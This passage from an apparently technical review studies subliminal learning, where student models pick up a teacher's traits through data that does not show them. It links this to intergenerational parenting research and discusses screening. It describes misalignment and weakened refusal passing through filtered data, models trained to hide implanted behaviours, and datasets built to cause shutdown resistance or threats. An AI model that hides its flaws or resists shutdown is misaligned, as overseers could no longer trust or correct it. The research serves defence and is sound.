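Earlier trials also tend to favour practice. Bernard and colleagues describe a 2005 meta-analysis in which 15 programmes had, on average, almost no effect on disorganised attachment. Programmes that tried only to make mothers more sensitive did better than those that worked on how mothers viewed their own attachments, or on social support. In a later trial with parents reported for maltreatment, 20% of the children had disorganised attachment after eight visits focused on sensitivity, compared with 56% of the control group.

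A small trial from 1998 tested what the reflective part added. Ten mothers watched videos of themselves with their babies and received advice. Another ten had the same advice and also discussed how their childhoods affected their parenting, while ten more had neither. Four children in the advice-only group had disorganised attachments, compared with three in the discussion group and two in the untreated group, but the groups were far too small for these differences to mean anything.

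Byron Egeland, who had led the Minnesota study, helped to test a programme that offered mothers much of what the successful Minnesota mothers had reported. It provided a long, supportive relationship with a visitor and help in understanding their own upbringing. Among the 135 children assessed, 41% of the treated group had disorganised attachments, compared with 19% of the control group. Bernard and colleagues report no significant effect in either direction, but the result is a reason not to assume that what distinguishes successful parents will help others when a programme supplies it.

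### Nurse visits and recorded maltreatment

The longest follow-up comes from Elmira, a small city in New York State, where between 1978 and 1980 researchers enrolled 400 women expecting a first child. Most were teenagers, unmarried or poor. Nurses visited one group an average of nine times during pregnancy and 23 times before the child's second birthday. The nurses talked with them about health, caring for the baby, and the mother's plans for education, work and further children.

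Olds, Eckenrode and colleagues (1997), in *Long-term effects of home visitation on maternal life course and child abuse*, followed up 324 of the women when their children were 15. State records showed an average of 0.29 verified reports of abuse or neglect per mother among those whom nurses had visited throughout, against 0.54 in the comparison group. This measures actual maltreatment, or at least the part that reached the authorities.

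HomVEE, the American government's review of research on home visiting, gives the study its highest rating but notes some weaknesses. The team placed six women in the same group as a housemate instead of assigning them at random, and it raised the odds of receiving one of the treatments in the last six months without adjusting for this in the analysis. David Olds developed the programme as well as studying it. The reduction in maltreatment was significant in the whole sample, but the other gains the paper reports, such as fewer arrests and less time on welfare, appeared among poor unmarried mothers and weren't significant overall.

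That reduction may have had little to do with how mothers understood their pasts. A later analysis of the Elmira families, summarised by Miller (2023) in *Research-to-Practice Brief*, found that having fewer children and spending less time on public assistance accounted for about half of the effect. According to NHVRC, an American resource centre on home visiting, the programme didn't significantly reduce maltreatment among the 21% of mothers who reported more than 28 incidents of domestic violence. The trial shows that visits can prevent maltreatment, but because the researchers did not select women for a history of abuse, it doesn't show that visits stop abused parents in particular from repeating it.

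Some attempts to repeat the result have succeeded and others have not. The table draws on *Nurse-led home-visitation programme for first-time mothers in reducing maltreatment* (2022) by Robling, Lugg-Widger and colleagues, who ran the English trial, and on *Follow-up study on the long-term effectiveness of the home-visiting program "ProKind"* (2025) by Kliem, Sandner and colleagues, who are following the German families.

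| Trial | Mothers enrolled | Child's age at follow-up | Measure | Result with nurse or midwife visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elmira | 400 | 15 | Verified reports of abuse and neglect | About half as many |
| Netherlands | 460 | 3 | Reports to child protection agencies | Fewer |
| Germany | 755 | 7 | Abusive and neglectful parenting | Less |
| England | 1,618 | 7 | Social services records | No difference |
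| South Carolina | 5,670 | 2 | Severe injuries and indicators of abuse and neglect | No difference |

The two largest trials found no benefit. Two years may have been too short to see one in South Carolina, because in other American trials the benefit grew after children turned four. That can't explain the English result. The English trial's main measure was whether social services had ever classed a child as "in need", a broad category that includes disabled children, but narrower measures such as child protection plans showed no difference either. English mothers in the control group already had about five home visits from public health nurses, so the programme had less to add than in Elmira.

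Older summaries report larger reductions. The Community Guide's *Violence Prevention*, which covers studies up to 2001, gives a median reduction of 38.9% in episodes of maltreatment among high-risk families. In a more recent programme in Durham County, North Carolina, nurses saw families only one to three times after a birth and put them in touch with local services. According to JTG Foundation's *Nurse home visiting program reduces child maltreatment and emergency care usage*, the programme cut investigations for maltreatment by a third by age five in a trial covering 4,767 children. A few visits leave little time for a mother to work through her childhood, so practical help is the more likely explanation.

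### Programmes built on reflection

Minding the Baby, developed at Yale, directly targets reflective functioning. A nurse and a social worker visit young first-time mothers from pregnancy until the child turns two. Kliem and colleagues describe two American trials, with 105 and 124 mothers, in which children of visited mothers were more likely to be secure and less likely to be disorganised. The first trial also found fewer child protection reports. These reports are close to a measure of actual maltreatment, but a sample of 105 families will contain few of them. The visitors also offered health care and social support, so the results can't be credited to reflection alone.

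A Danish team had less success with FACAM, a programme based on mentalization, which means nearly the same thing as reflective functioning. Each mother had a support person and could choose individual sessions or a parenting course. *Effects on maternal mental health and parental functioning* reports that, a year after the birth, these mothers did no better than mothers with usual care on any outcome, including reflective functioning. Since the programme didn't increase reflective functioning, we can't learn from it how an increase would have affected the children. The researchers suspect that usual care in Denmark was already too good for the extra help to make a visible difference.

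*Dyadic attachment-based therapies for infants and young children with mental health problems*, a review, describes another study that directly compared a brief therapy in Fraiberg's tradition with guidance on how mother and baby interact. The study found no difference between them, though the researchers assigned only some of the families at random. Overall, the trials support teaching parents to behave differently. The evidence for adding insight comes mainly from the follow-up by Stronach and colleagues.

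### Four suggestions for models

In most of these trials, researchers treated the mother and then tested her child. The closest equivalent for language models would be to treat a student model, train another model on its outputs, and test the new model for the flaw. But a developer can start with the student itself, and four ideas from the family research are specific enough to try.

One lesson from treating families is that supplying a good example works better than removing bad ones. In the trial by Cicchetti and colleagues, the usual services focused on keeping children physically safe, and almost none of those children became securely attached, whereas both treatments helped mothers respond better to their children. To test this on models, a developer could find the prompts on which a teacher's flaw is likely to show, then train one student on data without those prompts and their answers,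 and a second on data that keeps the prompts but takes the answers from a model without the flaw. If the idea carries over, the second student should show less of the flaw than the first, with no loss of ability. A third student should get the same number of clean answers to unrelated prompts, to check whether any extra good data would have the same effect.

It may also help to name the pattern. ABC coaches give parents a phrase for their automatic reactions so that parents can notice when they happen. MacAulay, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived Pathways of Change in an Interpersonal Violence Intervention for Mothers*, interviewed 43 Canadian mothers who had finished a course on recognising violence in relationships and its effects on children. The mothers credited the course with changing how they thought and behaved, but they were volunteers, there was no control group, and their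 accounts emphasised self-compassion. A developer could train two student models on the same flawed answers, add a note for one of them that says what the flaw is, and then test both without the note. A third student could get a note naming a flaw the answers don't contain. If it does as well as the student given the accurate note, naming the actual flaw isn't what helps. The notes could also teach the trait they describe.

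The Stronach follow-up suggests that understanding why a behaviour is wrong adds to the benefit of practising a different one. To test this on models, two students could train on the same corrected answers, one with explanations of what was wrong with the originals and the other with an equal amount of neutral text. They might well score the same on situations like those in the training data, just as the two groups of children did straight after treatment. A difference would be more likely in unfamiliar situations or after further training on something else. The explanations shouldn't come from the flawed teacher, because students can pick up a teacher's rationalisations along with its answers.

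Finally, a model may be unable to detect a trait it has inherited, so someone else has to check for it. ABC relies on a coach who watches the parent, and one of the Finnish parents sought help only after her mother-in-law objected to her shouting. A developer could ask a student model whether it has the trait and compare its answer with its behavior in tests. The developer could also have the student grade its own answers and compare those grades with the grades from a judge built on a different base model. If the student gives good grades to answers that the judge marks as flawed, the developer can't rely on the student's own reports. The developer would also need to test the judge on answers with known flaws, since it may share the student's blind spot.

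### Where the comparison fails

These suggestions are hypotheses, and the family trials provide no evidence about whether they work for models. The most basic difference is that distillation trains a student model to match its teacher, and nothing matches a child to a parent so closely. Children grow up among many people, and some decide to do the opposite of what their parents did. So although most parents who were maltreated as children don't maltreat their own, this is no reason to expect most student models to escape their teachers' flaws. Families also have no equivalent of the way a student model can pick up its teacher's preference for owls by training on lists of numbers the teacher generated.

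Some of what helped families has no counterpart in a model. Half of the Elmira effect came through family size and welfare, which don't apply to a student model. A student may also have nothing like a child's attachment to a parent, since it can train on its teacher's text without ever interacting with the teacher. If a developer adds answers from a better-behaved model, they are just more text to train on, and calling that model a supportive adult doesn't explain their effect. Reflection is also a doubtful match, because developers can train a model to explain fluently why a flaw is wrong without the explanation affecting what the model does in other situations.

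Other differences favour the developer. Cicchetti and colleagues lost track of 43% of the families assigned to ordinary services, and many mothers refused treatment. A developer doesn't lose copies of a student model in these ways, and can start them from identical weights, change one thing about the training of each, and repeat the experiment to see how much the results vary by chance. The developer can therefore separate the effects of explanation and practice far more cleanly than any family trial has. The developer can also edit the weights directly, or abandon a student and train another from the base model, so a remedy borrowed from families has to work better than either of these options, as well as better than no treatment.

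## How a trait passes through training data that does not show it

In subliminal learning, a student model takes on a trait that a developer can't find by reading the training data. But the developer chooses the student and how it trains, and those choices can change transfer from almost none to nearly complete.

### The owl experiment

Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a system prompt telling it to love owls, then asked it to continue short sequences of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reuses the method and gives a typical example, in which the request lists five numbers and asks for up to ten more, and the teacher continues with 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They train a student, a fresh copy of the original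 model without the owl prompt, on the remaining replies, then ask it for its favourite animal in dozens of differently worded questions. A control student trains on numbers from a model that had no owl prompt. The evidence for subliminal learning is the difference in how often the two students name the owl. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher. They filtered out numbers with negative associations, but the student still produced harmful outputs, according to Nature Asia. The effect is therefore a safety problem, but most later work has returned to animal preferences because it is easy to count how often a model names a given animal.

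Nobody has detected the teacher's preference for owls by inspecting its numbers. Cloud and colleagues had another model judge the data, and showed the data to a model as examples in its prompt, but neither method identified the trait. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. The same numbers, such as 123 and 678, were common in both sets.

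The transfer occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. This is the most useful clue to how the transfer works, and the only part of the effect with a proof.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that a student with the same initial weights as its teacher tends to follow the teacher, whatever data it trains on. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same reasoning, which takes only a few lines for squared error.

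Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that both models start from, and suppose that learning the trait has moved the teacher by a small step $d$, to $\theta_0 + d$. Write $f(x,\theta)$ for the outputs that a model with weights $\theta$ gives on input $x$. Because $d$ is small,

$$f(x,\theta_0+d) \approx f(x,\theta_0) + J d,$$

where the matrix $J$ records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The student, still at $\theta_0$, now trains to reduce $\tfrac12\lVert f(x,\theta)-f(x,\theta_0+d)\rVert^2$. The gradient of this error at $\theta_0$ is $-J^{\top}Jd$, so a training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the student by

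$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top}J d.$$

The inner product of two steps is positive when they point partly the same way. Here it is

$$d\cdot\Delta = \eta\, d^{\top}J^{\top}Jd = \eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

because a squared length can't be negative. Nothing in the argument depends on what $x$ is about. The inner product is zero only if the teacher's change made no difference to its outputs on $x$. And if the teacher's step was a gradient step towards loving owls, a small enough step by the student can't, to a first approximation, take it away from loving owls.

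In a made-up example, a model has two weights and outputs $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The teacher and student start with the same weights, and learning the trait raises the teacher's first weight by 0.1. On the input $(1,2)$, the teacher's output is therefore 0.1 higher than the student's. To reduce this gap, a training step raises the student's first weight by $0.1\eta$ and its second by $0.2\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The student has moved towards the teacher, although most of the movement was in the second weight, which the teacher never changed.

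The argument fails if the student has a different base. The student's own matrix, $J'$, determines how it corrects its errors, so the inner product contains $J'd\cdot Jd$, which can be positive or negative, instead of a squared length. The errors also reflect every other difference between the two networks, and these usually have a much larger effect than $d$.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers one small step, but real students take hundreds or thousands, and after the first they are no longer at $\theta_0$. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the alignment lasts, using a toy version of the experiment, also from Cloud and colleagues, in which a small network learns to recognise handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning.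 The student starts from the same weights as the teacher and learns only to match those three extra outputs, on images of random noise.

Over 100 runs, the students recognised 55% of real digits on average, where guessing would give 10%. On 78% of training steps, the change in the student's weights pointed partly towards better digit recognition. The average cosine between the two directions was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When Kitkana and Arora removed the component towards digit recognition from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the three meaningless outputs as well as before. So in this network, a very weak pull repeated over many steps caused the transfer. Li and colleagues also explain that these students learn better from noise than from real images because noise activates every part of the network, while real images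 activate only some of it.

A language model trained on number sequences differs from this toy in two further ways. First, the student sees only the tokens the teacher wrote, not its full outputs. Averaged over enough samples, training on tokens pushes the student in the same direction as training on full outputs, but each sampled number is mostly chance, and the theorem doesn't specify how many a student needs. Second, the owl teacher's weights never changed. Its preference for owls came from a system prompt, so strictly speaking there was no step $d$ for the student to follow. The theorem also doesn't predict which traits will pass, since an inner product can be positive and still too small to matter.

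### Which numbers carry the trait

Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that language models link particular numbers to particular animals. A model's last layer has far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens, so the model can't raise the probability of one token without also changing the probabilities of others. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087", and a prompt containing "087" can make the model favour owls. A teacher that loves owls would therefore write "087" a little too often, and a student that learned to write "087" would become more likely to answer "owl".

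Simon Schrodi and colleagues tested this in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR. Students still picked up the trait when trained only on tokens without such ties. The signal came instead from what the researchers call divergence tokens, which occur at the few positions in a sequence where a teacher that loves owls and one that loves cats would write different things next. When the researchers left these tokens out of the training loss, most of the transfer disappeared. They could also pass on the trait by training a single early layer of the student.

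How much the order of the numbers matters seems to vary from model to model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a biased teacher used each number at the start of its answers, then drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies. These random sequences kept 40 to 92% of the transfer in three versions of Pythia-160M, a very small research model, but only 5 to 36% in four OLMo models with about a billion weights. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its answers removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, and Schrodi and colleagues had found the same in Qwen and Gemma models. So frequencies alone can transfer much of a preference in some small models, while the context of each number matters more in larger ones.

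*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, November 2026) shows that training on numbers can make a model favour an animal even when no teacher model produced them. Long and Paulo trained a small Llama model to produce numbers drawn uniformly at random, and estimated how far training on each number would push the model towards naming a chosen animal. They then trained a new copy on the same sequences but left the 27% of numbers that most discouraged the chosen animal out of the loss. The share of answers naming an elephant rose from 17% to 80%, and for cats it rose from 2% to 54%. Leaving out the numbers that most favoured elephants reduced the elephant rate to almost zero, and leaving out a random 27% changed nothing.

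Long and Paulo had to choose an animal before they could score the numbers, so their selection put the preference into the data, as a biased teacher's choices would otherwise have done. The result still shows that ordinary random numbers already push a model slightly towards or away from each animal, and that training can add up these pushes. The pushes were spread widely across the numbers. Leaving out any one tenth of the ranked numbers shifted the elephant rate roughly according to that tenth's place in the ranking, which is evidence against the idea that a few special tokens cause the whole effect. The most effective numbers also differed between models, even between models trained by the same recipe from different random seeds. Long and Paulo call this a preliminary note and don't know why the method works.

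### A direction passed from teacher to student

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a student trained on tokens that carry a trait, such as a love of owls, picks up the trait by learning a steering vector. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in a certain direction when added to its activations (the intermediate values it computes). The researchers ran a model with and without the prompt about loving an animal and took the average difference in its activations as the teacher's vector. They measured the shift that training produced in the student the same way.

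The two vectors pointed in similar directions, and Blank and colleagues tested both by adding and removing them:

- When they added the teacher's vector to a model without the prompt, that model's numbers passed on the preference. When they removed the vector from a teacher that still had the prompt, nearly all the transfer disappeared.
- When they added the student's vector to the untrained model, it acquired the preference. When they reversed the shift in a trained student, it lost more than half of the preference.

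This account also helps explain why preferences for some animals transfer and others don't. Blank and colleagues measured how well each of 16 animals' vectors could steer a Qwen model directly, and this largely predicted which preferences a student would pick up. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect when added directly, and none of those preferences passed to students. The account also fits the theorem, because a prompt that acts like a small fixed push on the activations is close to a small change in the model, which the owl teacher seemed to lack.

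In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that when they steered a teacher with a vector, its students reproduced that vector at the same layer. When they prompted the teacher instead, the students didn't reproduce the vector, although they picked up the preference at least as well. Part of the disagreement with Blank and colleagues may come from how each group obtained its vector. Hadley and Gultepe took theirs from requests such as "Tell me about" an animal, while Blank and colleagues took theirs from the prompt that gave the teacher its trait, and the two vectors may not be the same. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried and failed to train a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that one vector accounts for most of the effect. Blank and colleagues themselves say that it doesn't account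 for the whole effect.

Another experiment by Hadley and Gultepe bears on whether the link between animals and numbers comes from meaningful associations the model has learned. For example, a model that loves cats might write more nines because cats have nine lives. If such associations carried the trait, damaging them should weaken the transfer. The researchers added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. So the link seems to depend at least partly on arbitrary features of the particular network, and a network with different features would not decode the numbers in the same way.

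Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested several of these ideas as predictors of transfer. In twelve settings, they measured how much training on each of 30 teachers' outputs raised the student's probability of naming each of 30 traits. These gains had correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 with the effect of steering with the teacher's prompt vector, 0.28 to 0.72 with a simpler comparison of how two traits shift the teacher's choice of outputs, and −0.13 to 0.44 with two measures based on entangled tokens. Activations thus predict transfer better than entangled tokens do, but prediction is weaker evidence than intervention. In Tang and colleagues' small models, the link between steering and transfer was no longer detectable after they controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference.

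The evidence is strongest against entangled tokens as the full explanation. The divergence-token and steering-vector explanations are compatible, because the first describes where the signal is in the text and the second describes what it changes in the student.

### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Most of these experiments use LoRA, which leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The rank of the addition sets how many independent directions it can use. Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that transfer rose and then fell as they increased the rank. Preferences for cats passed best at rank 8 and preferences for eagles at rank 64. Nothing passed with full fine-tuning, in which all the weights can change. If they were right, a developer could avoid the problem by not using LoRA.

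Feng and colleagues have since shown that they were not. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a much higher one. When the learning rate was tuned for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer with full fine-tuning, using stochastic gradient descent, the plainest training algorithm, which counts against a claim by Blank and colleagues that transfer requires a more elaborate algorithm.

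Feng and colleagues' explanation is that a low rank constrains the student. A student with many free weights and few examples can memorise the examples, but a constrained student has to find something simple that explains them all, such as "the writer loves cats". Penalties that keep the weights small had the same effect as a low rank, making high-rank students pick up a preference they had barely shown before. More data also worked, provided the examples were new. Forty passes over 10,000 sequences had less effect on high-rank students than two passes over 25,800.

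This is a problem for developers, who use such restraints to keep a student from changing more than it should. LoRA is popular because it needs little compute and changes the original model less, and large datasets are an attraction of distillation. However, these experiments tested only simple preferences, and Feng and colleagues suspect that more complex traits would pass best at higher LoRA ranks.

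### How much passes, and of what

Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the original experiment on open models in September 2026 and confirmed the effect, but its strength varied. It was stronger in Qwen than in Gemma, and Ministral hardly showed it. Preferences for politicians passed more strongly than preferences for animals. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump, a Qwen student gave his name in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. When the teacher favored elephants, dogs or tigers, Qwen students became less likely to name that animal. Chess moves also passed on preferences, but less well than numbers did. Single-digit numbers worked better than three-digit ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

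*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) studied a trait that matters more for safety. The researchers weakened two teachers' tendency to refuse harmful requests by subtracting a "refusal" direction from their activations, more strongly in some runs than in others. Each teacher then answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and students with the same base model as their teacher were trained on the answers. The researchers gave every model 100 harmful requests and counted how many it complied with. Their transfer ratio is the student's rise in compliance divided by the teacher's, so 0 means none of the rise passed to the student and 1 means all of it did.

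| Strength of steering | None (control) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 teacher | 1% | 14% | 45% | 94% | 97% |
| Llama-2 student | 2% | 1% | 5% | 25% | 33% |
| Llama-2 transfer ratio | – | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 teacher | 4% | 23% | 59% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 6% | 12% | 25% | 41% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 transfer ratio | – | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

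The Llama students stayed safe until their teacher complied with nearly everything, while the Qwen students deteriorated along with theirs. A developer who had tested only a mildly damaged Llama teacher would have wrongly concluded that damage doesn't pass to students. The ratios have limits because the students trained on ordinary prose, which may have carried signs of the teacher's change that numbers could not, and because the experiment had no comparison with a teacher steered in a random direction.

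Useful abilities can pass as well. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher specially trained to count the letters in words answered unrelated questions. A student trained on those answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. The researchers describe this as strengthening an ability the student already had in a weaker form.

A student can pick up a different trait from the one its teacher had. Zhao and Zhong found that a teacher with a preference for the colour emerald raised its student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75.3% of their 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, usually one from the same group, such as a similar colour or an animal of the same kind. A test for the teacher's exact trait could therefore understate how much the teacher had influenced the student.

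A student can inherit a teacher's preoccupation with a subject without inheriting the teacher's attitude to it. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that hated cats. Those students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did make a difference for owls and the colour crimson, which students of hostile teachers rarely named as favourites. When the researchers replaced the text-reading part of an image generator with a student, the generator drew the teacher's animal more often, but not the teacher's favourite colour. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences for animals and faces also passed between models that read both text and images, again with strength that varied by target and model.

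### Changes of prompt

Small changes in wording can suppress the effect. Schrodi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough. Nief and colleagues traced some of this fragility to the system prompt. They trained Qwen students on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under Qwen's default system prompt, which gives the model's name and maker. With that prompt, the best student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers. Without a system prompt, it did so in 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% of an untrained model. In students that had learned to love cats or eagles, switching off the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

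The student had evidently tied the preference to something present throughout its training. A trait picked up under one prompt may not appear under another, but developers often train and deploy a model under the same standard prompt, where the trait shows most. A developer that tested the student under a different prompt would get a reassuring result that didn't apply to its users. The form of the question also matters. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned their teacher's animal when answering everyday questions.

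### Choosing a student

The developer's main decision is whether the student should share a base model with the teacher. Tang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence, because they separately varied the things that make two models "the same". For the table, they counted the students that named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any control student did, and measured how far those students rose above their own controls. "Starting weights" means the random weights before pretraining, so only the first row involves a shared base model.

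| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

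A different base model cut typical transfer to a small fraction of its same-base level but didn't eliminate it. In one run between models that differed in both starting weights and data order, the rise was 61.1 points. Transfer also fell less steeply among the OLMo models, where the median rise was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 for models with different starting weights and pretraining text. The Pythia models are tiny by current standards, and the strongest transfers between different ones often came after such long training that the student's language got worse. But Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models in their experiments with larger models. Blank and colleagues found similar evidence in Qwen and OLMo, where a vector taken from one model was little help in predicting numbers the other had written.

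Using a different base model protects the student less in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and learns from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues found that students sharing the teacher's base did not consistently pick up traits more readily. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. No animal appeared in the text, but the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for animal names, so much of this transfer wasn't hidden in the usual sense. When the researchers removed those names from the loss, almost nothing passed from the smallest Pythia model to a larger one.

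A developer with a suspect teacher has good reason to choose a student with a different base, especially when training on sampled text. The drawback is that a shared base makes it easier to train on the teacher's probabilities and to combine several experts. Products with different names can descend from the same weights, so a different name does not guarantee a different base. A different base also gives less protection against traits that leave traces in ordinary answers, which is how blackmail and censorship have passed between model families. In a related method called phantom transfer, a preference for an entity such as the United Kingdom passed between models through filtered answers to everyday instructions. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators found faint signs of the preference in the text.

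A base model that seems immune in one study may still pick up traits under other training choices. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students named their teacher's animal almost every time. Ministral seems a candidate for an immune base, but van der Weijden and colleagues tested it with only one set of training choices. A model that picks up little from its own copies may also pick up more from another teacher. Tang and colleagues found that models develop the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one at different stages of pretraining, and that swapping which model is the teacher and which is the student can greatly change how much passes.

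A developer can test whether a trait passes through data that does not show it, using the teacher and student models it plans to use. It could give the teacher a harmless preference, have it produce data for the real task, and filter out any mention of the preference. It would then train one student on that data and a control student on data from the unmodified teacher. The learning rate, LoRA rank, amount of data and system prompt should match those planned for the real student, because each can turn a weak effect into a strong one. If the preference passes to the student, the developer knows that this kind of transfer can happen between the two models. If it doesn't, a more complex trait might still pass, since nearly all the evidence on this kind of transfer comes from simple preferences, such as those for animals or colours.

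## Screening the teacher and its data before training

Before training, a developer can check the teacher and the data it produces for flaws. It makes sense to start with the teacher, because most data screens work only when the developer already knows which trait to look for.

### Listing the teacher's flaws

Behavioural tests should use the same system prompt and kinds of request that will generate the training data, because a flaw may appear in only one kind of task. For example, *Introspection Adapters* (2026), a study that trained models to report behaviours they had learned, planted a flaw that made a model add spelling mistakes when a user asked it to fix spelling. A standard safety test is unlikely to include that request.

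User reports cover requests that testers did not think of. OpenAI found the goblins while investigating complaints about something else. A teacher built only to produce data has no users, so its developer may need staff to use it for a while first.

Comparing the teacher with models from other families helps show which habits are peculiar to it. Comparing it with its predecessor misses any habits both models inherited. Software can make some of these comparisons before anyone has named a flaw. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) compared the word probabilities of a small OLMo 2 chat model with those of its base model. The words whose probabilities had risen most included "always", "often", "typically" and "avoid". Those are harmless, but a similar count over longer answers might have turned up "goblin" without anyone searching for it.

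The developer can also ask the teacher about its flaws. *AuditBench* (2026) built a collection of models with implanted hidden behaviours and found that the models often confessed when asked directly. It then trained them not to confess, because a model with a real flaw might conceal it. A denial is therefore weak evidence that the teacher has no flaw, though a confession is worth following up.

### How much a clean test proves

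Suppose a flaw appears in a fraction $p$ of answers. The chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a flaw appears in none of 300 trials, its true rate could still be about 1%, or about 0.1% if it appears in none of 3,000. In a dataset of 1.2 million answers, the size of OpenThoughts 3, those rates would mean 12,000 and 1,200 flawed examples. The possible rate is higher if the judge misses some flawed answers. If the judge catches 80% of them and finds none in 300 trials, the true rate could still be about 1.25%.

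The limit also applies only to the mix of prompts in the test. If a teacher gets half of its spelling corrections wrong, and one prompt in a thousand asks for a correction, the overall rate of the flaw is 0.05%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once, the developer would need about 6,000 random prompts, but only five spelling requests.

An automated search can find rare behaviours that ordinary sampling would almost never reach. One model writes prompts, reads the teacher's answers and revises the prompts to draw out a particular behaviour. Because these prompts are not a random sample, the search cannot estimate how common the behaviour is, and the $3/n$ limit does not apply when it finds nothing.

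### Why reading the data is not enough

Keyword filters and judges find examples that show a trait, such as an answer with a goblin in it. They miss problems that no single example shows. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Anthropic used a dataset of business skills to train Claude Opus 4.7 and found after release that the dataset had made the model less honest.

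To study such cases, Ye and colleagues built 6,575 datasets, most with about 150 ordinary-looking prompts and answers. They produced candidate datasets with several automated methods, trained a small Qwen model on each, and kept those that made one of eight behaviours more common, such as resisting shutdown or threatening the user. One dataset consists of everyday questions, but the model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. Most of the datasets (72%) also made the behaviour more common in all five other models the team tried.

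The team then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and predict which behaviour each would cause. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several behaviours. A version of GPT-5.6 scored 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets caused. In 57% of trials, it picked the behaviour the dataset was built to cause, compared with 21% for the researchers.

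In 20% of the datasets in the collection, all three AI auditors failed to pick the intended behaviour from a list of eight. Part of the search favoured data that would fool a reader, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary data has hidden effects. Some of the effects also disappeared when the team trained again on the same data. Still, a strong model is evidently better than a human expert at spotting hidden effects, though neither can rule them out by reading a dataset.

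### Predicting behaviour from average activations

Other screens run a model on the data to estimate what the data would do to a student. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, give the untrained student each example and record its activations at the last token. They average these over the dataset to get a vector $\bar h$ for each layer. Then they ask the model test questions, such as who its favourite leader is, while changing its activations $a$ to

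$$\tilde a = a + \alpha\,\bar h,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. If the model now names Ronald Reagan more often, they predict that training on the data would have the same effect. Persona vectors, by contrast, are directions that researchers extract for a trait they have already named.

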